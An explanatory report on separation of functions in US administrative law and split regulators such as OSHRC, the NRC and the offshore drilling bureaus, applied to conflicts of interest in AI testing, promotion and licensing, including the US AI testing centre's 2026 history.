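# Separation of functions in bodies that both evaluate and operate AI

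## What separation of functions means in administrative law

Separation of functions is a rule of administrative law, the law that governs how government agencies act. It keeps the people who investigate or prosecute a case out of the decision in that case. The rule exists because many agencies do work that constitutions usually divide among three branches of government. They write rules as a legislature does, investigate and prosecute people who may have broken those rules, and decide, much as a court would, whether there was a violation.

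A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually also tests it and decides whether to release it for use. Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to block their release, while other arms of the same governments promote and buy AI. Testers also use AI models to judge other AI models. Lawyers have long been suspicious of a prosecutor who also judges. Whether any of these arrangements deserves the same suspicion depends on what exactly lawyers suspect and on how much the law does about it, which is less than people often suppose.

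### The reasons for the rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is a good example of an agency that investigates, prosecutes and decides the same cases. The Ninth Circuit described the process in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). A consumer or competitor complains about a company. Commission staff investigate, and if they find enough evidence, the Commission issues a formal complaint. A Commission lawyer then argues the case before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer whom the agency employs. Finally, the Commission decides whether the company did what the complaint alleged.

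Critics attacked this pattern in the 1930s, and in 1939 President Roosevelt asked his attorney general to appoint a committee to study it. The committee, under Dean Acheson, reported in 1941, and its work shaped the Administrative Procedure Act, which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946. (The dates come from ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure.)

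The committee gave two reasons for keeping investigators out of decisions. First, an investigator knows things that never came out at the hearing, where the accused could have challenged them, and is likely to let them slip into the decision. Second, "a man who has buried himself in one side of an issue" can no longer weigh it dispassionately. The Ninth Circuit called this a "will to win". Having investigators put everything they know on the public record largely solves the first problem, but the only remedy for the second is to have someone else make the decision.

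The committee split on how separate the functions should be. Shulman (1981), in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*, recounts that a minority wanted one agency to make rules and another to decide cases, as with the Internal Revenue Service and the Tax Court. This is external separation, in which the functions belong to different organisations with different heads. The majority preferred internal separation, in which prosecutors and judges work for the same agency but may not consult privately about a case. It thought complete separation was costly, duplicative and unnecessary for fairness. Congress sided with the majority.

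### Section 554(d), clause by clause

The separation rule is in 5 U.S.C. 554. Under the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the section covers only cases that another statute requires an agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Lawyers call this formal adjudication.

Under subsection (d), the employee who presides at the hearing, today usually an administrative law judge, must normally write the initial or recommended decision. The employee may not consult anyone on a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part, and may not work under the supervision of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.

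The central prohibition is that an employee or agent who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part in the decision, or advise on it, in that case or a factually related one. This also applies to the agency's internal review of the decision. The employee may still speak as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings, where the other side can answer. Because the bar applies case by case, an FTC lawyer who prosecutes one company may still advise the commissioners about another company in an unrelated case.

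In *Grolier*, the Ninth Circuit considered how far this rule extends. The company sold encyclopaedias door to door, and the FTC had charged it with deceptive practices. Four months before the hearings ended, the administrative law judge disclosed that he had been legal adviser to an FTC commissioner from 1963 to 1971, while the agency was investigating Grolier on and off. He said he did not remember working on the matter. Grolier argued that the law should presume he knew everything the agency knew in those years. The FTC argued that the bar covered only staff of its investigating and prosecuting branches, and so could never apply to an adviser. The court rejected both arguments. It held that disqualification depends on what the person did and saw, whatever the job title, and that a judge who once saw private evidence is disqualified even if he has forgotten it. The company must prove the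 judge's involvement, but the agency cannot defeat the claim by refusing to disclose anything. The court set the FTC's order aside and sent the case back.

Subsection (d) has three exceptions. It does not apply to applications for initial licences, to cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers, or to "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". The last exception is the most important, because it lets the commissioners who vote to charge a company later vote on whether it is guilty. Congress accepted this as unavoidable in a body responsible for both jobs.

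The Act separates staff within an agency, case by case, so a common description of it as separating rulemakers, prosecutors and judges is too simple. It lays down different procedures for rulemaking and adjudication, but one agency may do both, and Shulman notes that the Act requires no separation of functions in rulemaking. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) based its reading of the statute on this distinction between rulemaking and adjudication. A rule sets policy for the future, so the officials who write it benefit from talking freely to the staff who know the subject. An adjudication usually decides whether somebody did something wrong, so the accused needs protection against the accuser privately advising the decision-maker.

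Some judges and scholars would go much further and read the Constitution as forbidding any one agency or official to hold more than one of the legislative, executive and judicial powers. Herz and Stack (2022) describe this "anti-accumulation principle" and argue against it. Several Supreme Court justices have expressed support for the principle. It is not the law, and if fully adopted it would undo the internal structure of most of the agencies described here.

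### Two gaps that an AI regulator would meet

Suppose Congress created an agency that had to approve powerful AI models before release. Section 554(d) might well not keep the agency's testers away from the officials who decide applications, even if Congress required a formal hearing on each one.

One difficulty is section 554(a)(3), which exempts "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The classic examples are the grading of grain, the inspection of locomotives and the refusal of a pilot's certificate. In 1941 the attorney general's committee explained that a hearing adds little in such cases because the decision depends on the judgement of the person who examined the ship or the wheat, and a second official who heard the inspector testify would know less than the inspector did. The government also read "solely" generously in the early years, treating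 it as enough that a test mainly settled the issues.

A law might bar the release of any model that scored above a fixed level on a test of, say, help with biological weapons. Such a law would fit the exemption's wording but would be a doubtful fit with the reasoning behind it. A grain inspector applies a settled method to a sample, whereas the result of an AI test depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out a dangerous ability and on where somebody set the threshold. A developer could usefully contest both at a hearing. A court could rule either way on whether the exemption applied. If it did, none of section 554 would apply, including its rules on notice.

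The exception for initial licences is a more serious obstacle. The Act defines a licence to include almost any agency approval or permission, which would plainly cover a pre-release approval. Shulman traces the exception to a view held in Congress that a first application resembles rulemaking. For example, when the Civil Aeronautics Board licensed an airline for a new route, it weighed passenger traffic and the number of existing routes, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

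The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that agencies should not use the exception for initial licences where a case was accusatory in form and turned on sharply disputed facts. Shulman reads "accusatory" to mean a charge that someone broke a law or rule. He also reports that adding the word "initial" left renewals, suspensions and revocations under the separation rule. On that reading, the testers at an AI licensing agency could advise privately on whether to approve a new model, but not on whether to withdraw an approved one for breaking its conditions. It is less clear which rule would apply to an updated version of an approved model. In 1947 the government took the view that a licensee's own request to modify a licence counts as an initial application, but in 1957 a federal appeals court refused to treat a licensee's request to convert a gas pipeline to petroleum products that way. Shulman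 thought these distinctions outdated, since agencies now grant and revoke many licences on scientific grounds, without alleging misconduct.

A legislature that wanted testers and deciders kept apart in AI licensing would therefore need to write that into the new statute.

### The constitutional floor

Where the Act does not apply, constitutional due process still sets a minimum, which is strictest about financial interests. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing liquor by a mayor who earned a fee for judging only when he convicted. He had made $696.35 this way on top of his salary. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who drew the same salary whatever the verdict and had only a remote connection with the fund that received the fines. A judge can be disqualified even without a personal fee. In *Ward v. Monroeville*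 (1972), the Court disqualified a mayor who was responsible for his village's finances, to which fines from his court contributed a substantial part.

The Constitution is much more permissive about the mere combination of functions. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, on suspicion that he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate and split fees. When the same board proposed to hold a hearing on suspending his licence, a lower court stopped it. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that anyone who objects to one body both investigating and judging must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in its officials. They reasoned that finding enough evidence to bring a charge differs from finding guilt, so a board that later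 clears the doctor is not admitting a mistake, and they noted that judges also sign arrest warrants and then preside at trials.

The Court left open the possibility that particular facts could show an intolerable risk of bias. It also distinguished the situation of a decision-maker who has to review his own earlier decision, which raises problems that Larkin's case did not. After losing in the lower court, the board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and keeping the others away from it, which suggests that internal separation was not very hard to arrange.

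*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) is an example of what remains forbidden. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then district attorney of Philadelphia, wrote "Approved to proceed on the death penalty" on a memorandum about Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille refused to step aside from Williams's case and joined the ruling that reinstated the death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that a judge may not hear a case in which he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision." The majority feared that such a judge would want to validate what he had done before. It did not matter that decades had passed, that many other people had worked on the case, or that Castille's vote might not have changed the result.

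*Withrow* and *Williams* can be reconciled because the law allows an institution to both accuse and judge, while an individual doing both raises concern. Kuehn's *Bias in environmental agency decision making* finds the same pattern in the lower courts, which regard combining the roles in one person as "inherently suspect" but generally accept dividing them between people in the same office, provided the decider is free to act independently. Critics still object that agency heads escape the principle, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* describes the permissive reading of *Withrow* as the accepted view for decades.

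In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused George Jarkesy, who had raised about $24 million for two investment funds, of misleading investors. Since 2010, Congress had let the SEC seek civil penalties from people like him before its own judges instead of in federal court, and the agency did so, imposing a penalty of $300,000. The majority criticized concentrating "the roles of prosecutor, judge, and jury" in the executive branch, but it based its holding on the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trial in suits like those of the old common-law courts, and *Withrow* remains good law.

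*Jarkesy* changed who has the final say on certain fines, but a newer case has limited its reach. In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold penalty orders that the Federal Communications Commission had issued against telephone carriers over customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), those orders are not binding until the Justice Department wins a new jury trial in which the agency's findings carry no weight. An agency may therefore still investigate, find facts and name a sum. A fine on an AI developer for lying about its safety tests would closely resemble the fraud penalties in *Jarkesy*. Refusing to approve a model imposes no penalty, so *Jarkesy* probably does not affect that power.

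### The case for keeping functions together

Separation has drawbacks, which is presumably why agencies do not have more of it. The usual defence of combining functions begins with expertise. The staff who have spent months examining a reactor or a chemical plant know the most about it, and strict separation keeps them away from the officials who have to decide. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted "unnecessarily stringent" rules against private contacts. A separate inquiry, the Rogovin Report, said the rules isolated the commissioners from detailed safety questions. Shulman, who was working in the agency's legal office at the time, points out that these rules went well beyond what the Act required. The inquiries are therefore evidence against excessive separation,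 but provide little evidence about ordinary levels of separation.

At a hearing on a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear plant, the Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to take no side so that they could advise the head of the agency afterwards. Opponents of the plant sued, arguing that staff whose job was to protect the environment had given up that job in order to stay neutral. They lost, but they had identified a real drawback, since staff who must remain fit to advise whoever decides a case cannot also argue hard for one side.

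*The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (ACUS, 1986) notes that although internal barriers separate an agency's staff, the chains of command meet at the top, which lets the agency "speak with a single voice" on law and policy. External separation gives up that coherence. After Congress gave workplace safety cases to an independent review commission in 1970, the commission and the enforcing agency came into conflict over whose reading of the law should prevail. The other main argument against external separation in 1941 was cost, and two bodies still need two sets of experts.

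Critics have long complained that no agency can fairly judge the cases it has brought. ACUS studied whether people get fairer decisions from separate bodies but could not tell. It called fairness "unquantifiable" and declined to recommend either model. The argument for external separation therefore rests mostly on principle and appearances. It still has some weight, since a regulator whose decisions nobody trusts has a problem even if the decisions are right.

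Internal separation can also fail. The SEC (2023) disclosed that, for a period, its databases had allowed enforcement staff to open memoranda written by the staff who advise the commissioners on decisions. According to Insurance Journal (2023), an internal review found no evidence that this had affected any outcome, though outsiders had to take the SEC's word for it. The agency still dismissed the pending cases, roughly 40 of them according to Schroeder's report for Reuters. Putting the two functions in separate bodies would have made such access much less likely.

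### The functions found in AI oversight

AI oversight involves different functions from the FTC's work. It includes little prosecution but a great deal of building and selling the product, which the FTC never does. The table lists six functions and the combinations that most closely resemble the conflicts in the cases above.

| Function | What it involves | Combination closest to the classic conflict |
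|---|---|---|
| Build or use | Training, deploying or selling a model, or using one in oversight work | With deciding: a company approves the release of its own model |
| Promote | Helping the AI industry grow | With testing or deciding: one body has a dual mandate, a duty to promote an industry and to police it |
| Set standards | Writing test methods and safety thresholds | With building: a developer writes the standard it must meet. Regulators commonly set standards and also decide cases |
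| Test | Examining a model or its developer's practices and reporting the findings | With building, or with taking payment from the builder |
| Decide | Approving release, ordering withdrawal, imposing a fine | With investigating the same developer for a violation |
| Investigate accidents | Finding out why a system caused harm | With having approved the system, since the investigator may have to fault an earlier decision of his own |

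A large weakness of the analogy is that most AI testers do not decide anything. If an AI safety institute finds that a model helps computer hackers, it writes a report, and the company still chooses whether to release the model. US law is lenient toward bodies that only investigate and find facts. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a federal civil rights commission to work without a tribunal's procedures for this reason. Section 554(d) also does not apply to a private company's choice about its own product, however many functions the company combines.

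Due process protects an accused person from a judge who is too keen to convict, whereas the worry with AI is mostly that a tester or a company will be too keen to approve. The people who would bear the harm are not parties to that decision. Shulman describes a similar concern in administrative law, where opponents of a licence were alarmed that staff who had argued for the applicant could then advise the agency in private. But the Act's exceptions are widest for initial licensing, where this problem arises.

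Of the two worries from 1941, the one about private information doesn't apply well to AI evaluation, because inside knowledge of a model makes someone a better tester, as long as the findings can be disclosed. The worry about the will to win does apply, since it can distort a test report as easily as a verdict, and so does the concern about money in *Tumey*. Courts may even be less forgiving of private evaluators than of agencies. Kuehn notes that their tolerance for colleagues in conflicting roles may not extend to two lawyers from the same private firm, one representing a party and the other advising the tribunal, because a public body that hires from outside can look for someone without the conflict.

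## Agencies that were split: workplace safety, nuclear power and offshore drilling

The Administrative Procedure Act puts barriers between people who work for the same agency. In a few fields, the US government has gone further and given conflicting functions to separate organisations. In workplace safety, the worry was the traditional one that an enforcer would also judge the employers it accused. In nuclear power and offshore drilling, the government was promoting an industry, or earning money from it, while also policing its safety, which is closer to the usual worry about AI.

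### Workplace safety

Congress made the workplace safety agencies separate from the start, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, after a long argument about how much power to give the Secretary of Labor. The House passed a bill under which an independent board would write safety standards, the Secretary would enforce them, and a commission would hear employers' challenges. The Senate wanted the Secretary to write the standards too, so that Congress could hold one official accountable for the whole programme, and its version prevailed. The Secretary acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is part of the Labor Department. Challenges go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of the department.

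Neither the Constitution nor the Administrative Procedure Act required this separation. In *Administrative Separation of Functions*, Mintz (1998) traces the separate commission mainly to Senator Jacob Javits, who thought it closer to "traditional notions of due process" than a single agency could be. Mintz had been the Labor Department's associate solicitor for workplace safety from 1970 to 1982, so he knew the arrangement as an enforcer.

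An employer cited by OSHA has 15 working days to contest the citation. If the employer contests it, one of OSHRC's administrative law judges hears the case. The judge's decision becomes final unless one of the three commissioners orders a review by the full commission. The losing party may appeal to a federal appeals court.

Mintz notes that the attorney general's committee warned in 1941 that separate agencies would quarrel and that nobody would clearly be in charge of policy, which is roughly what happened. ACUS found in 1986 that Congress had not said whether OSHA or OSHRC should settle questions of law and policy, which caused unnecessary conflicts and left the courts unsure whose view deserved more respect. Congress had largely avoided the problem when it set up a similar pair of agencies for mines in 1977, so ACUS blamed the drafting of the 1970 Act more than the split. It recommended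 that a separate tribunal accept the rulemaking agency's reading of a safety standard unless that reading was arbitrary or contrary to law.

The U.S. Supreme Court took much the same position five years later in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991). An inspector had found that CF&I Steel had given 28 employees respirators that fitted too loosely to protect them from carcinogenic coke oven fumes. The Labor Department proposed a $10,000 penalty under a rule requiring a "respiratory protection program". OSHRC threw out the citation because it read that rule as covering only training in respirator use, since a different rule dealt with fit. The inspector acknowledged that he might have cited the wrong rule. An appeals court thought both readings possible and deferred to OSHRC, reasoning that a body that decides cases must be able to say what the law is.

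The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that when the Secretary and OSHRC both offer reasonable readings of an ambiguous safety rule, courts must follow the Secretary's. It reasoned that the Secretary wrote the rule and knows its purpose, and sees many more workplace problems than OSHRC, which sees only the citations that employers contest. CF&I objected that this exposed employers to a prosecutor's biased interpretations, which Congress had created OSHRC to prevent. The justices thought employers were protected enough because OSHRC would find the facts independently and could reject unreasonable readings. They limited the holding to this statute and left Congress free to divide the powers differently elsewhere. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court narrowed this kind of deference generally. Courts now defer to an agency's reading only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous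 after they have tried the ordinary methods of interpretation.

*Martin* restored much of the coherence lost by splitting the functions, but it left employers with narrower independent review than the structure suggests. OSHRC can rule against OSHA when the facts don't support its case, but it has little say over what the rules mean.

### The commission without a quorum

OSHRC's more serious problem has been a shortage of commissioners. Any one commissioner can direct a case for review, but deciding it takes two votes, so a lone commissioner can add cases to the queue without being able to decide them.

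From April 2023 Cynthia Attwood was the only member. Her term ended in April 2025, and the commission then had no members at all until November. OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) gives the results for the full commission, by fiscal years ending in September:

| Fiscal year | Cases resolved | Cases pending at year's end | Average age of pending cases |
|---|---|---|---|
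| 2023 | 17 | 20 | 12 months |
| 2024 | 0 | 32 | 16 months |
| 2025 | 1 | 33 | 26 months |

The one case resolved in 2025 ended in a settlement, which needed no vote.

These delays matter because an employer who contests a citation does not have to fix the hazard or pay the fine until the case is final. In a letter to Attwood, the Democratic representatives Scott and Adams (2024) quoted an estimate that a challenge could delay the correction of a hazard for five years or more. According to Bloomberg Law's *House Democrats Raise Concern for OSHRC Backlog, Judge Vacancies* (2024), they asked her to stop directing cases for review until the commission was full again. She had directed 12 cases for review in the previous fiscal year and directed two more before she left. An empty commission does less damage in one respect than a commission with one member, because the judges' new decisions become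 final when nobody can direct a review.

Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) mentions a poultry plant where a second worker was killed while the company was appealing OSHA's action over an earlier death. It is hard to know whether a faster appeal would have prevented the second death.

The 33 cases waiting for the commissioners equal about 2% of the 1,753 that OSHRC's judges closed in fiscal year 2025. The judges closed all but 49 of theirs without a hearing or a mandatory settlement conference, whereas the waiting cases are presumably among the more contested ones, and some could have clarified the law for other employers. The vacancies also don't explain all of the delay. Investigate Midwest found that the judges' average time per case had risen since 2015 from under 18 months to more than two years, while their caseload fell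 by more than half.

OSHRC still had no quorum in early December 2026. The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025 and he became chairman the next month, but National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) notes that a single commissioner cannot issue decisions. OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 36 pending cases, the oldest before the commission since October 2021. In October and November 2026, OSHRC announced that it had taken at least three more, including one about an electric shock at a data centre under construction in Illinois. In April it had predicted that it would issue 11 decisions by the end of September if it regained a quorum, but it did not regain one.

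The president nominated a second member, Michael Doyle, in August. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* page, he has been on the full Senate's calendar since November 18, awaiting a vote. Every decision needs two votes, so if the Senate confirms him, the commission will be able to decide most of its 36 cases, provided that he and Snare agree. Snare is not participating in two of them, and those would have to wait for a third commissioner.

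OSHRC has been unable to decide cases before. National Law Review reports that it was down to one member for much of 2019, with 24 decisions waiting by the end of October. The equivalent commission for mines had filled only two of its five seats until March of that year and could not decide cases either, according to JD Supra.

Splitting an agency creates a second set of posts to fill, and while the tribunal lacks a quorum, nobody can decide the cases it has already taken for review. Multi-member commissions and Senate confirmation are partly to blame, since combined agencies such as the FTC can lose their quorums too, and a separate tribunal with a single head might be safer. The delay favours the employers in those cases because the 1970 Act suspends the duty to fix a hazard during a challenge, but it would have favoured OSHA if the duty had stayed in force.

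### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a dual mandate. From 1954 it licensed privately owned reactors, and it was also responsible for helping to create a private nuclear industry.

The conflict appeared in the first contested case, over an experimental reactor that the Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build near Detroit in 1956. The AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety reported that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC approved construction anyway, arguing that the company could settle the open questions before it applied to operate the plant. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, but nobody was hurt. The AEC was willing to proceed despite its experts' doubts, although a regulator with no interest in promotion might also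 have thought a construction permit premature but harmless.

The AEC's handling of unwelcome research was a clearer sign of bias. In 1964 and 1965 it had scientists update an earlier study of the worst possible accident at a large reactor, and they estimated that such an accident might kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the work and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics.

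The AEC tried internal separation, but mostly separated the wrong people. *A Study of the Separation of Functions and Ex Parte Rules* (1980), by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reconstructs the history. For the Detroit case, the AEC set up a "separated staff", who argued the agency's position at the hearing and could not advise the commissioners privately. By 1957 this group included the whole licensing division, which reviewed reactor safety. The rest of the staff could still advise the commissioners privately, and nothing seems to have excluded the people whose job was to promote nuclear power.

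This odd result arose because the AEC was trying to solve a different problem. The NRC study concludes that the separated staff was meant to make hearings fair, as in a court, and had little to do with the conflict between promotion and safety. A 1959 memorandum by the AEC's general counsel treated the two problems as one, and the NRC study suggests that some of the later confusion began with it.

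In December 1957 the AEC separated promotion from regulation by replacing a division that did both with two new ones. Both reported to the same general manager, who reported to the commissioners. In the following years the AEC also tightened its rules on private contacts. By 1961 the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy was complaining that the commissioners had only lawyers and personal assistants to help them decide cases, none of whom were qualified in reactor safety. The staff also complained that the commissioners' opinions dealt mainly with procedure rather than science.

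Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC no longer had reactors of its own to develop, but it kept the AEC's practice of barring its entire regulatory staff from advising commissioners on licensing cases. After Three Mile Island, investigators partly blamed this barrier for poor communication within the agency. The NRC study found it unclear whether the rules had caused any of the seven failures the investigators listed. In one of them, commissioners did not know that an NRC division had refused to take over responsibility for a plant from another division, though no rule about hearings prevented anyone from telling them. The study came from inside the agency, but its argument about this example is convincing.

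Complaints that the regulator was too close to the industry continued after its dual mandate ended. A House subcommittee titled its 1987 report *NRC Coziness with Industry*. The best-documented later example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by December 31 so that its owner could look for cracks in the reactor's lid, but then agreed to let it run until February. When the owner inspected the lid, it found that acid had eaten a deep cavity through the steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, officials with no duty to promote nuclear power weighed a company's finances much as a promoter might have.

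Others make the opposite complaint, that a body with no stake in new reactors has a strong incentive to refuse or delay them. People will blame the NRC for an accident at a reactor it approved, but few will blame it for a reactor that was never built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025. His executive order accused the agency of guarding against remote risks without considering the downsides of doing so, and told it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also noted that very few reactors approved since 1978 had entered service.

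That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, when costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. In the 2010s the NRC licensed several reactors that utilities then chose not to build. NRC refusals are therefore not the main explanation, though its long and expensive reviews may well have discouraged companies from applying.

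Another order signed the same day told the Energy Department to set up a pilot programme for test reactors outside its national laboratories. The department would authorise these reactors itself, without an NRC licence. It had always overseen the safety of its own research reactors, so the power was not entirely new. But the department also funds and promotes new reactor designs, and using that power for private companies' prototypes partly restores the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

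### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and inspected their rigs. The royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, which gave presidents and Congress an interest in more drilling.

The Interior Department's inspector general reported two scandals at the Minerals Management Service. In 2008 he found that nearly a third of the staff in a Denver programme, which collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, had accepted gifts or hospitality from companies they dealt with. A report released in 2010 described similar behaviour at an inspection office in Louisiana, mostly from before 2007. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. These were serious failings, but the agency's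 combination of functions does not obviously explain them, because an inspector at an agency responsible only for safety can also want a job in the industry.

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety, and the presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed this combination. It concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency at the expense of safety. It also found that MMS had lacked the money, training and engineering experience to keep up as drilling moved into deeper water.

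Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had ordered the split in May 2010, before the commission reported. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management now handles leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handles inspections, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects the money. The commission thought this did not go far enough and wanted Congress to protect the safety agency from political pressure by giving its director a fixed term and requiring technical expertise. Congress did not pass such a law, and all three bodies remained under the Secretary. The separation is therefore weaker than in the other two industries, and a later Secretary could largely reverse it without new legislation because it rests on a Secretary's order.

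The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added Interior's management of oil and gas to its high-risk list in 2011, partly because it was worried about the reorganisation. In 2016 the GAO reported that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in improving its investigations and was still using policies from before the explosion.

### Money, appointments and expertise

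The splits changed who works for whom. OSHA's managers do not supervise the judges who hear its cases, NRC staff have no reactor programme to defend, and offshore inspectors no longer work for the office that collects royalties. It is much harder to tell whether the splits made anyone safer. Regulators tightened the technical rules after both Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, so the earlier or simultaneous reorganisations are not the only possible cause of later improvements in safety.

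The president still nominates the leaders on both sides of each split, often from the same pool of people. For example, Snare was deputy solicitor of the Labor Department until he joined OSHRC, and had once been acting head of OSHA.

A separate body also needs its own budget, even when it cannot act. OSHRC spent $5.2 million on commission-level work in fiscal year 2025, when it closed one case, although some of that money paid for tasks such as docketing and answering records requests. The NRC has a different problem, because federal law requires it to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

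Expertise was the hardest thing to create by reorganising. The GAO found that the Interior Department struggled for years after 2010 to hire and keep petroleum engineers, because oil companies paid much more.

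## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States has no agency that licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. It has a small testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which examines models when their developers agree to share them and cannot stop anyone from releasing one. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that helps write technical standards and does not regulate. The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it took its present name because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

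CAISI does not regulate anyone, but its duties combine testing with promotion, and the White House took a growing role in running it during 2026. Several members of Congress now want to create an AI regulator in the same department, which could have both of these problems and also the power to block a model.

### The centre's duties

The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that amount to four different jobs.

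| Job | Duties |
|---|---|
| Contact for industry | Serve as the companies' main point of contact in the government for testing; make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators |
| Standards | Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing | Lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons; compare American and "adversary" systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
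| Defence of US industry abroad | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments; help ensure US dominance of international standards |

Standards and testing go together well, since people who run tests find out which methods work. Asking the testers to defend American companies abroad as well creates a problem. Suppose CAISI found that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a foreign government restricted the model because of that finding. CAISI would then have to decide whether to oppose the restriction as "unnecessary". Although it could honestly conclude that the foreign government was right, staff who saw the dispute coming would have had a reason to write a milder report.

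Tests of Chinese models raise the opposite worry, because the centre has a duty to secure American dominance in standards, and a report that a Chinese model is insecure helps American companies compete with that model. Even if the report is accurate, a foreign buyer could reasonably discount it. The obvious remedy would be to test American models in the same way and publish both sets of results.

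The centre's role as industry's point of contact creates a milder conflict. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the centre's testing can stop supplying its models.

This mixture resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, except that the AEC could refuse a licence. If CAISI were biased, it would do harm by misleading other officials, companies or buyers who relied on its reports. In 2026, however, the officials who made the most important decisions about AI models do not seem to have relied much on the centre.

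### From April to November 2026

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward that company. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and that the administration had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The government was therefore a dissatisfied customer of a company whose models its testing centre examined.

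In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements for the centre to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing had continued.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the result as a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer networks to gather intelligence and so has uses for a model that is good at finding security flaws.

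The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and the centre would probably keep testing models internally.

NIST later published at least one notice anyway, announcing that the centre had completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. A policy of publishing notices about Chinese models but not American ones would be a clear case of promotion distorting testing. One notice is not enough to establish such a policy, and officials may simply have seen less reason for secrecy because anyone can download GLM-5.2.

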